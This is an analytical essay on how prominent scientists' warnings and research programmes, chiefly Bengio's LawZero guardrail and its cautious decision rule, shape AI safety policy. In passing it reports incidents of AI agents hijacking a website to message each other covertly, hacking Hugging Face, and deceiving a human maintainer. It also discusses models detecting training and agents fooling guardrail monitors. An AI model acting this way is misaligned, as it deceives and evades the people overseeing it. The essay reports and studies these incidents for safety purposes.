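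How much people already know about AI risk seems to matter a great deal to how they respond to a warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a March 2026 talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who wanted the risk to be a global priority barely moved, from 93% to 96%, because nearly everyone already agreed. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

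These people chose to attend an evening event about the end of the world, so their averages are weak evidence about anyone else. The difference between newcomers and experts is more interesting, and it fits what happened when researchers gave AI experts safety articles to read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a slight shift towards concern, too small to establish that the readings had any effect. The experts liked an excerpt by Stuart Russell best.

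A warning from Hinton should therefore be most persuasive to people who haven't thought about AI risk, and least persuasive to the researchers who would have to work on it. His reputation might make that difference larger or smaller. These studies don't show whether it does, because none of them gave one group a warning from Hinton and another group the same warning from somebody else.

### What Americans think now

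By late 2026 most Americans were uneasy about AI. A poll by AP-NORC, a centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found this in all of them. In one, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

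The Quinnipiac question is the closest to what Hinton warns about. A person can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, schools or a nearby data centre. Even the 73% includes people who are only "somewhat" concerned, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated extinction well below more ordinary harms when they could compare them. Public unease is not new. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, reviews earlier public polls and finds that concern consistently outweighed excitement, although many people chose a middle answer when offered one.

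A majority in both parties gives politicians a reason to act. Whether they pass a law depends on how much voters care about AI compared with other issues, which none of these figures measures.

### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

If any public warning about AI changed policy, it was probably the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The 22-word statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. CryptoCraft's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* names some of the signers: Hinton and Bengio, the company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the US congressman Ted Lieu, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

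Eight days later the British government announced a summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park that November. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that by then existential risk from AI had come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks. Britain turned its AI taskforce into a permanent institute to test advanced models. That institute, since renamed, ran the evaluation Christiano cited in Toronto, in which a Claude agent deceived a human maintainer. In this case a warning seems to have led to an organisation that does research.

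It is much less clear that the scientists caused it. The British government had announced £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April, a week before Hinton's interview with the New York Times and five weeks before the statement. The original plan was as much about building and adopting AI as about its dangers, so the warnings may have changed how the taskforce used the money, which would be a smaller effect than creating it. The heads of the leading AI companies had also met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in the week before the statement. They too were telling him about the danger, and their word may have counted for more than a professor's because they made the product.

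Even if the statement did lead to the summit, it is hard to divide the credit among the signers. If it would have worked just as well with any one name missing, then each signer's counterfactual contribution was zero, even though there would have been no statement if none of them had signed. Hinton's absence would have mattered more than most, because his name was first on the list and many newspapers led with it. Without him, though, they might have led with Bengio, whose name was second.

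Hinton was probably not the reason for the White House meeting with AI company heads on 4 May 2023. It took place three days after the Times article, which is short notice for the White House. The European Union's AI Act was also well under way by then.

The warnings in 2023 were also weak on what a government should do in response. Hinton had no policy to offer, saying "I'm not a policy guy" in the interview Royle reports. More than 1,100 people in technology had just asked for a six-month pause on the most advanced systems, which Hinton called "utterly unrealistic". According to Daniel, Hinton wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety. An official who took both warnings seriously would have had to choose between a pause and continued development.

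### The statements of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another US non-profit, published the next big statement. Unlike the previous one, it called for a specific measure, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside people as different as Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

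No ban followed. The nearest thing to a result in Washington came almost a year later, when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The bill resembles the statement, which may have made the idea seem less eccentric. But by then AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, which gave the bill's sponsors a much more concrete reason to act than the statement's signatures did.

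The letter that Hinton and Bengio signed with about 400 scientists in October 2026 asks for something narrower than a ban on superintelligence. As Constantin describes it, the signers want an international organisation to write rules for containing models capable of hacking and to log each failure. Diplomats could negotiate this more easily than a ban, because a country can agree to report failures without agreeing that AI might kill everyone. The request also clearly reflects the summer's events. Less than two months later, it's too early to say whether any government will take it up.

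Hinton probably helped the letter get noticed. Constantin's article begins with Hinton's quote about "alien beings" and his quarrel with Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip company Nvidia. People who came to read about the quarrel also read about the letter, though some may have remembered only the quarrel.

### The Senate briefing

Hinton's briefing to US senators on 16 September 2026 is the best-documented case of his speaking directly to legislators. It looks at first like a success for public warning, since Congress was paying far more attention to AI that month than before. The order of events suggests otherwise:

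- On 4 September, Irwin described a Congress with its mind on other things. The Senate was in recess until the 14th. News had just come out that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it to leave messages for each other.
- On 9 September, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Sanders was inviting senators to a private briefing. His letter pointed to a post by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI, his former employer, took the dangers seriously. The same day, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) covered criticism of Congress for failing to act on warnings from insiders.
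- By 11 September, dozens of lawmakers in both parties were promoting new proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026).
- On 16 September, Hinton spoke.

Much of the change had happened before Hinton arrived. Sanders called the briefing in response to the incidents and Coxon's resignation, so it was more a result of the alarm than its cause. Hinton was also one of three invited experts. The others were Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face and so could tell the senators what the agents had done.

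Hinton's one-year deadline for Congress came out of this closed briefing but became another public warning that reached readers abroad. Within about a week, Fourlis's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) had reported it in Greek and NewsTomato's *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임* (2026) had reported it in Korean.

There is little sign that Hinton's warning moved legislation. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* describes House Democrats that month asking the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. They were in the minority and he controlled the calendar. Warnings often stall because the legislators who want to act don't control the agenda, and a more persuasive scientist wouldn't change that. By Hinton's own account, the senators who came to hear him were already worried, so he may have given them better arguments but can't have persuaded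 them to worry.

### The Dublin meeting

On 13 November 2026 the leaders of the EU's 27 countries held their first summit discussion devoted to AI. They heard from two outsiders, Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). Stanciuc wrote that morning in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (2026) that the organisers had put competitiveness first on the agenda. Mensch was therefore addressing the main topic and Hinton a secondary one.

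The results matched the agenda. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the leaders called for more investment. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, expected about €30 billion to go into seven large computing centres for AI, and said Europe's wider technological ambitions would need at least €500 billion. On safety, António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation. He said the EU would return to AI governance in February 2027 and would make AI's effect on society a central theme of a summit later that year.

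This falls well short of the comparable resources Hinton asked for in 2023, because the sums Xinhua reports are for building AI capacity. But the meeting could not have produced a new law that day. The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* describes the format as one for open political discussion, and leaders use such meetings to decide what to take up later. A speaker could hope for little more than a place on the February agenda.

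Even that may owe little to Hinton, because European officials already had plenty of reasons to put safety on an agenda. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that a co-founder of Google DeepMind had called the recent incidents "early warning shots" a month earlier, at a different event in Dublin. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said hacking and "rogue" AI were undermining trust in the technology.

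### New researchers

Warnings can also work without governments, by persuading talented people to work on safety. Hinton asks young researchers to do this, and in principle recruiting them could be his most valuable effect. If one listener in a hundred thousand became a good safety researcher, an audience of ten million would yield a hundred, which is a lot for a small field.

There is little evidence on whether warnings draw researchers into AI safety. The Harvard survey shows that an event can make newcomers more worried, but it measured their beliefs only on the night and did not track their careers. People who already do AI research are best placed to switch, and the expert survey suggests that reading about safety barely changes their views. Warnings can also take years to have an effect. Bengio understood Russell's argument years before he acted on it, and he says ChatGPT changed his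 mind. If a survey had asked him in 2024 how he came to AI safety, he might have answered "Stuart Russell", "ChatGPT" or both, depending on the wording of the question.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, surveyed people working on long-term risks about their influences in 2020. That was three years before Hinton began warning anyone, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable survey of people who entered the field since. Fellowship programs and laboratories could run one cheaply by asking applicants what first made them take the risk seriously and what made them apply. The two answers might well differ. Someone could start worrying because of a Hinton interview on YouTube, then do nothing until a friend mentioned a job two years later. Hinton, the friend and whoever paid for the job would all deserve some credit.

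### How much of this is Hinton's doing?

Public concern about AI rose in the years when Hinton was warning about it, but his warnings may not have caused the rise. In the same years, hundreds of millions of people began using ChatGPT, AI agents broke into other people's computers, and company heads and employees gave warnings of their own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and faster development then made people worry.

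Public concern also affects how often Hinton appears. Journalists and senators call him when they are already alarmed, so his appearances cluster in periods when concern is rising for other reasons, with September 2026 a clear example. Anyone who plotted his appearances against public concern would find a close match and overestimate his influence.

A fair estimate would measure his counterfactual contribution. If the Bletchley summit had a 70% chance of taking place without Hinton and a 75% chance with him, then he deserves credit for five percentage points of a summit. Those numbers are invented, but some kinds of evidence would help to replace them with better ones:

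- **An experiment on the messenger.** Researchers could show people an identical warning from Hinton, from a professor they've never heard of, from the head of an AI company and from nobody in particular, and question them again a month later. The gap between Hinton and the unknown professor would show what his name adds.
- **A moment when he made news and AI didn't.** His Nobel Prize in October 2024 comes close. The committee chose the date, and the prize was for work from the 1980s, so the timing had nothing to do with any new model or incident. A jump in concern just after it, among people who had heard the news, would be better evidence than anything from 2026.
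- **The drafting history of laws.** Legislative staff know which clauses they added and when. If a requirement for safety approval before release first appeared in a draft after Hinton had recommended it to the sponsor, that would count for more than a photograph of the two of them.
- **The likely replacements.** Sanders had Tegmark and Cotra, and would probably have held his briefing without Hinton. Some of the interviews Hinton gives would otherwise have gone to Bengio or Russell, and some to nobody.

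Hinton has probably become easier to replace as a public voice. In May 2023, few scientists of his standing were saying publicly that AI might take over, and he had just left one of the companies building it. By the autumn of 2026, senators could hear the same warning from people who had resigned from Anthropic that month, and could read about agents that had already escaped. Each new speech by Hinton probably adds less than his early ones did, unless he asks for something specific that others haven't.

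## Research programs founded by concerned senior scientists

Yoshua Bengio tried public warning before he started a research program. He was the first to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but the companies continued their work. According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), Bengio then decided that raising awareness wasn't enough. In spring 2024 he began the work that became LawZero.

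### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates what is true and how likely harm is, and has no goals of its own. In an April 2026 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he compares it to a good climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people do something stupid with it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals to be dangerous in the way they fear. Taking away any one of these should remove most of the danger. They plan to keep the intelligence, take away the goals, and limit the system's actions to outputting probabilities.

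The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and weights each one by how well it fits and how plausible it was to begin with. An inference machine then uses the weighted theories to answer questions. Suppose three theories explain why a bridge is vibrating, but give different predictions about whether it will hold a lorry. The inference machine should combine all three predictions in proportion to the theories' weights, rather than use only the highest-weighted theory, so that its answer is uncertain when plausible theories conflict. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes carrying out a plan harder.

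Scientist AI also needs different training data. An ordinary language model learns to predict what people write, and people flatter, lie and want to stay alive, so the model may pick up these traits. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a process called contextualization that is meant to prevent this. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the output of computer programs go into the dataset as facts. Everything else goes in as a record of who said what, and the system treats the truth of each statement as a separate unknown. If the claim that a drug works appears on a thousand web pages, the system has to explain why. The drug may work, or the claim may have been copied from a single press release.

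Bengio and his colleagues have three uses in mind for Scientist AI: helping scientists, helping to build more capable AI safely, and acting as a guardrail on other AI systems. LawZero is working on the guardrail first. When another company's agent proposes an action, such as sending an email or running a program, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified kind of harm. A simple piece of code blocks the action if the probability is above a threshold, which Bengio says society should set.

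The 2025 paper adds a demanding condition: the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI agent it guards, or the agent could find a way around it.

### The cautious decision rule

A guardrail that relies on the average of several theories can miss a disaster that only one of them predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a more cautious rule. Take an action about which three theories disagree:

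| Theory | Weight, given the data | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 |

The last column adds up to 0.0169, so the average probability of harm is about 1.7%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 3% would allow the action. But if theory C is right, the action is more likely than not to cause harm.

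The simpler version of the cautious rule uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product of weight and harm. Here that is theory C, whose product is three times B's, so the guardrail uses C's risk estimate of 60% and blocks the action.

The second version uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, and needs a number, α, to say what counts as plausible. It lists the theories from the most to the least likely, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything above it. B's share is 0.08 out of 0.98, or about 0.082. C's is 0.02 out of 1. So the result depends on α:

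- If α is 0.01, all three theories stay in, and the guardrail uses C's 60%.
- If α is 0.05, C drops out and the guardrail uses B's 5%, which is still enough to block the action.
- If α is 0.10, only A is left. The guardrail uses 0.1% and allows the action.

How cautious the rule is therefore depends on the α someone chooses. Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's weight, but the chance that the weight ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is provably at most one in twenty. If α is less than a twentieth of that starting weight, there is at least a 95% probability that the true theory always stays on the list and the guardrail never underestimates the real risk.

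If the true theory started with a weight of 10%, α would have to be below 0.005, and the guardrail would have to take C into account. If it started at one in a million, α would have to be below 0.00000005. The list would then include some very strange theories, at least one of which would probably predict disaster from almost anything.

### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is that the true theory is among those considered at the start. If it begins with zero weight, no amount of data will change that. The assumption may be reasonable for a small physical system, but it is demanding for a world full of people, and Bengio and his colleagues list it among the problems still to solve.

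The simpler rule also requires the observations to be independent samples from a source that doesn't change, and it holds only after some unspecified number of them. The second rule needs neither condition, so it is much better suited to an agent that learns as it acts.

Both rules also assume that the system can compute the weights. Computing them exactly is usually impossible, so a neural network would have to approximate them, and the theorem doesn't cover the network's errors. Those errors matter more than usual here because an agent that keeps proposing actions might learn which ones the guardrail gets wrong.

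Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns, and learns from each payout which machines are likely to pay well. If a payout is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends, so seeking high payouts conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games for each setting and compared the cautious rules with the plain average and with a guardrail that was given the truth.

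With α close to zero, the second rule prevented nearly all the explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned very little. With α close to one, it rejected hardly anything and explosions were frequent. With α in between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler rule was about as conservative as the second rule with a low α.

This result is useful but not very encouraging. Caution greatly reduced the reward even in a game with about a thousand possible theories, where the computer could calculate everything. Risks also build up over time. If every action carried the 10% risk that a seemingly strict guardrail allows on each turn, the chance of an explosion over 25 turns would be about 93%.

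### The safety case of July 2026

The cautious rule protects people from an agent, but it relies on the guardrail itself being honest. LawZero has since tried to justify that assumption in its main theoretical work. On 2 July 2026 it released a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), contains a lot of argument but very little evidence so far.

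A system trained to predict well might learn to make its predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. The remedy is a condition on training called consequence invariance. Developers train the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, and nothing that happens because of its answers may affect the training. They may not choose between two saved versions of the model by checking whose forecasts did better after release. They may add later events to the next model's data as ordinary records.

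The predictor can still answer questions about consequences. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would make a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that number, the surrounding code has the predictor estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm, and how likely the same harm would be without an answer. The predictor estimates a 30% chance of harm if it answers, which is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the code withholds the prediction.

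The 2024 rule uses the worst plausible theory, whereas this guardrail uses the predictor's own estimate, which approximates the average over theories. For the action in the table, it would use 1.7%. It might still block the action, because the decision depends on how much the action raises the odds of harm. If the risk without the action were 0.1%, the odds would rise about 17-fold. But the caution now comes from where the designers set the limit and from how honest and accurate the estimate is.

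The central result is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks that fit the data equally well, taken at whichever level of fit makes that share largest. C is the most that training can multiply the share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. (Those numbers are invented.)

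The inequality follows almost directly from how its terms are defined, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think so but don't measure either. They argue that R should be small because serious harm takes coordination. To help a plot succeed, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many separate questions and keep its answers consistent. C should be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for doing that.

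I find the argument about C more convincing than the argument about R.

A plot that needed 50 safety checks to fail would almost never succeed by chance if the checks failed independently. But neural networks' mistakes often aren't independent, and one blind spot about a type of pathogen could make all 50 fail together. LawZero's design requires a minimum share of safety questions in training, which should expose some blind spots. R is also very hard to measure, because untrained networks almost never predict well by luck, so researchers can't sample accurate ones and count how many are dangerous.

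The paper explicitly excludes people who misuse an honest predictor, isolated honest mistakes, attacks through cleverly written inputs, and agents built on top of the predictor. It measures safety against what the predictor could reasonably conclude from its data, so even a perfectly honest predictor will miss a hazard if the data don't contain enough information to recognise it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the paper's argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

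### What LawZero has and what it has produced

Reports differ on how much money LawZero launched with. Axios put it at roughly $30 million, while *How to keep AI in check?*, from the Canadian outlet Be Giant, gives $40 million. These are probably the same sum in US and Canadian dollars, since US$30 million was worth about C$41 million in June 2025. Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail* lists the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences among the donors.

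A much bigger commitment followed on 16 September 2026, the day Hinton briefed the senators in Washington, when Canada and Germany announced support for LawZero. LawZero (2026) describes the commitment as "up to" C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and for computing power in Canada.

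LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that he could see the number reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 later.

Most of what they have produced is theory, including the 2025 proposal, the safety case and a non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). LawZero's *Research* page also lists an experiment that tests existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) rather than Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a text, then asked it which sentence it had been reading at the time. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because one of the disturbances resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model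 might be able to detect when it is being trained.

Bengio described a possible test of Scientist AI to 80,000 Hours. Researchers would continue training a strong existing model with LawZero's method and data, then see whether it becomes more honest without becoming less capable. If its honesty didn't improve, or its abilities collapsed, that would count against the approach. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

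### Can LawZero afford it?

Bengio says the mathematical guarantees require training a model from scratch, which would cost as much as training any other leading model. Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, puts that cost in the billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million at the time. The new government money helps a lot but doesn't cover the difference.

Bengio proposes starting with a cheaper version. LawZero can adapt an existing model, give up the guarantees, and use the results to persuade someone to fund the full version. He calls this an "anytime" plan because it should provide something useful whenever dangerous AI arrives, and something better if it arrives later. He thinks an early, rough guardrail would probably be adequate for its first task.

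LawZero's proof doesn't cover the version of the guardrail it can afford. That version may also fail the 2025 paper's condition that a guardrail be as capable as the agent it guards. Wiblin suggested using a weaker guardrail anyway, because Anthropic had been using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and a separately built system would at least be independent. Bengio agreed completely. An independent guardrail should catch many ordinary failures, but it is less reassuring against a smarter agent that is trying to fool it, which is the case that worries Bengio most.

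Wiblin also raised the possibility that the money would do more good elsewhere. If the risk of disaster is 50% and patching today's systems could cut it to 10%, eliminating the remaining 10% with a much better design would be worth only a quarter as much. Bengio replied that the two approaches aren't mutually exclusive, and that it would be a mistake to put everything into patches that a clever enough AI will learn to evade. That is a good argument for funding some of both, but it doesn't establish how much LawZero should get.

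### Can a system without goals be useful?

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that LawZero will always lag behind laboratories that let their AI explore. Good scientists run experiments because observation alone often can't show what causes what. If people who take a drug recover more often, the drug may work, or healthier people may be more likely to take it.

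The objection is weaker than it looks, because a system can learn from an experiment without running it. LawZero's dataset would include results from medical studies and other measurements, many of them from experiments that people ran. According to the 2025 paper, a predictor can also help design new experiments for people to carry out. This would be slower than an agent working by itself, which could matter a great deal in a race.

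The post also argues that Scientist AI's answers could be unsafe. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building an agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch that, but this depends on the predictor recognising the danger in a plan that may be long and unfamiliar. The safety case doesn't guarantee that the data will be sufficient for the predictor to do so.

In 2025, LawZero suggested that Scientist AI could make predictions as if it didn't exist, so that it couldn't influence events. This would have made it less useful, because a famous AI's election forecast would often be wrong if it ignored its own effect on voters. In LawZero's 2026 design, the predictor instead estimates what would happen if a particular answer were released. If several answers would each come true once people heard them, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

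Most companies want agents, though, and Bengio told Wiblin that he had focused too much on the non-agentic version when presenting the idea. He now thinks an honest predictor can become an agent. The surrounding system would use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and stay safe, then take the best one. He believes similar mathematics will cover this, but the July safety case doesn't. Such an agent would bring back goals, which Scientist AI was designed to do without, although they would be written down where people could check them.

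### Would anyone adopt it?

Wiblin asked why the leading companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if it might be safer and more capable. Bengio said they didn't really understand it, and admitted he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also thinks competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current method. A company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI could fall behind if the approach failed.

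He has since published the mathematics, so that excuse no longer applies. A guardrail is still much easier to adopt than a new way of training, because a company can add it to the monitors it already uses. Patriquin reports that LawZero hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Ramadori says LawZero would still celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought its product.

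A guardrail would help careless developers more than companies that already care about safety. But careless developers are also the least interested in a guardrail that blocks useful actions, and the slot-machine game suggests that a cautious one would block many. They would probably adopt one only if the law required it, and LawZero can't impose that requirement. Bengio accepts that technical work has to come with international agreements. He told Wiblin that he now considers a dictatorship built on AI more likely than accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid loss of control.

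### Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, with a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Like Bengio, he thinks the usual way of giving machines goals is a mistake, but he would still give them the goal of satisfying a person's preferences. The machines would start out unsure what those preferences are.

Russell and his colleagues formalized this as an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine has to learn this from what the person does, and sometimes it should ask.

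This gives the machine a reason to let someone switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10:

- If it acts at once, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits and lets the person decide, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person will stop it in the bad case.

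Waiting is best, and the machine doesn't need a special rule telling it to obey. But this depends on the machine being uncertain, because one that is sure the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting. It also depends on the person being fairly sensible. If the person chooses wrongly more than 40% of the time, the uncertain machine does better by going ahead without asking. A machine with a poor model of how people express their preferences could also become sure of the wrong thing and stop deferring when someone needs to correct it.

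Assistance games were hard to scale up. In 2025 Berkeley researchers, including Russell, trained an assistant that helped people build things in the video game Minecraft without being told what they wanted to build, and people needed fewer actions to finish. This came nine years after the original idea, and a Minecraft assistant is still far from one that works in the real world. Meanwhile, the leading companies trained their chatbots mainly with other methods, including RLHF.

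The centre's former members may turn out to matter more than its theory. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed assistance games with Russell as a doctoral student, became a professor at MIT. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, one of the centre's senior researchers, both went to Google DeepMind to work on safety. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit. Some of them would surely have entered the field without Russell. But in 2016 very few universities would supervise a doctorate on controlling advanced AI, so the centre probably made more difference then than a similar one would now.

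### Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees. By spring 2025 it had raised about $3 billion in total, and investors valued it at $32 billion. By the end of 2025 it had not released a product, a model, or a technical account of how it planned to make superintelligence safe.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that a good aim would be an AI that cares about sentient life. The idea resembles Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts, and neither man published a method or a test. Sutskever also said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, whereas the company had originally planned to go straight to superintelligence.

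Safe Superintelligence had the money and people for a research program but, judged by results that others can check, hadn't shown that it was one. There can be good reasons for secrecy, since publishing a method that makes AI both safer and more capable could help careless competitors, and a company with billions of dollars from investors also has commercial interests to protect. But outsiders can't tell whether a secret method works.

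### What a founder's name can supply

All three founders could raise money before they had results. Sutskever raised by far the most, although he published the least. His investors had reasons beyond safety, since he had helped make two of the field's biggest advances and the first company to build superintelligence could be worth an enormous amount. Donors to Bengio and Russell could not expect that kind of financial return. LawZero's access to governments also owes much to Bengio's fame. Canada's AI minister appeared in public with him and praised LawZero by name when it had about 40 staff and no product.

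A research program also gives researchers another place to work. When Bengio urges people to leave the leading AI companies, he can offer a few of them a job, which Hinton can't do.

The cautious decision rule is the clearest example of the effect on attention. Its key theorem is a variant of one that Michael Cohen, a researcher now at Berkeley, published with colleagues in 2022. Cohen also co-wrote the 2024 paper, the 2025 proposal and the safety case. The idea would therefore have existed without Bengio, but he brought expertise in training neural networks to approximate this kind of calculation, and his reputation helped turn a little-known line of theory into a government-backed laboratory.

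LawZero will have to build a guardrail to find out whether C and R are small, and whether the guardrail can reject dangerous actions without rejecting most of the useful ones. Bengio's reputation can't change the result. Russell had a clear idea, a respected centre and nine years, but the companies still trained their models another way.

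## Scientists who do research and warn at the same time

LawZero can build a guardrail, but it takes a government to make careless companies use one. Yoshua Bengio therefore does a lot of public work alongside his research. In about a month in autumn 2026:

- On 11 September he published an essay on why AI agents lie and cheat.
- On 15 September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, in an interview that appeared as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Canada and Germany announced their money for LawZero the next day.
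- On 23 September he briefed the UN Security Council.
- On 8 October he published an open letter asking safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.
- On 13 October Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported on the letter about containment that both men had signed.

Hinton's warnings take little time away from research, because he would otherwise have retired. Bengio has less time to spare. The Decoder reported that when he launched LawZero, he planned to step down as scientific director of the Montreal AI institute Mila to concentrate on it. When Transformer asked him in *‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026) whether anyone would solve alignment in time, he said he didn't know and wasn't confident enough to "just retire and let others do it".

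### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's most influential public work may be the least like a warning. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI, and he has chaired the work since. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) took comments from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The senior advisers included Hinton, Russell and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many predictions about AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed drafts, but the writers decided the final text.

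The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it isn't advocacy, and it carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent its chair's views. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio's own answer is to slow down, but he has to give it outside the report.

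In Pielke's terms this is arbitration, but even an arbiter influences what people argue about by choosing the questions. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. This was defensible, since a new UN panel would cover the wider field. Still, an official who reads only the 2026 edition will find a section on loss of control but none on bias.

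The United States isn't on the published list of countries that nominated experts, though China is. The report therefore has weaker formal standing with the US government than with the governments that nominated experts, even though the US government has the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Bengio tries to keep his roles apart. In the Transformer interview, he spoke as chair about the evidence, and then as a researcher about whether countries would reach an agreement. Pielke recommends this kind of openness about roles. It relies on journalists to report the distinction, as Transformer did, but headlines are too short to include it.

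### A complaint about the UN panel

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Mila announced the panel's preliminary report in July 2026. Two weeks later, Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that Bengio's campaigning had influenced the report.

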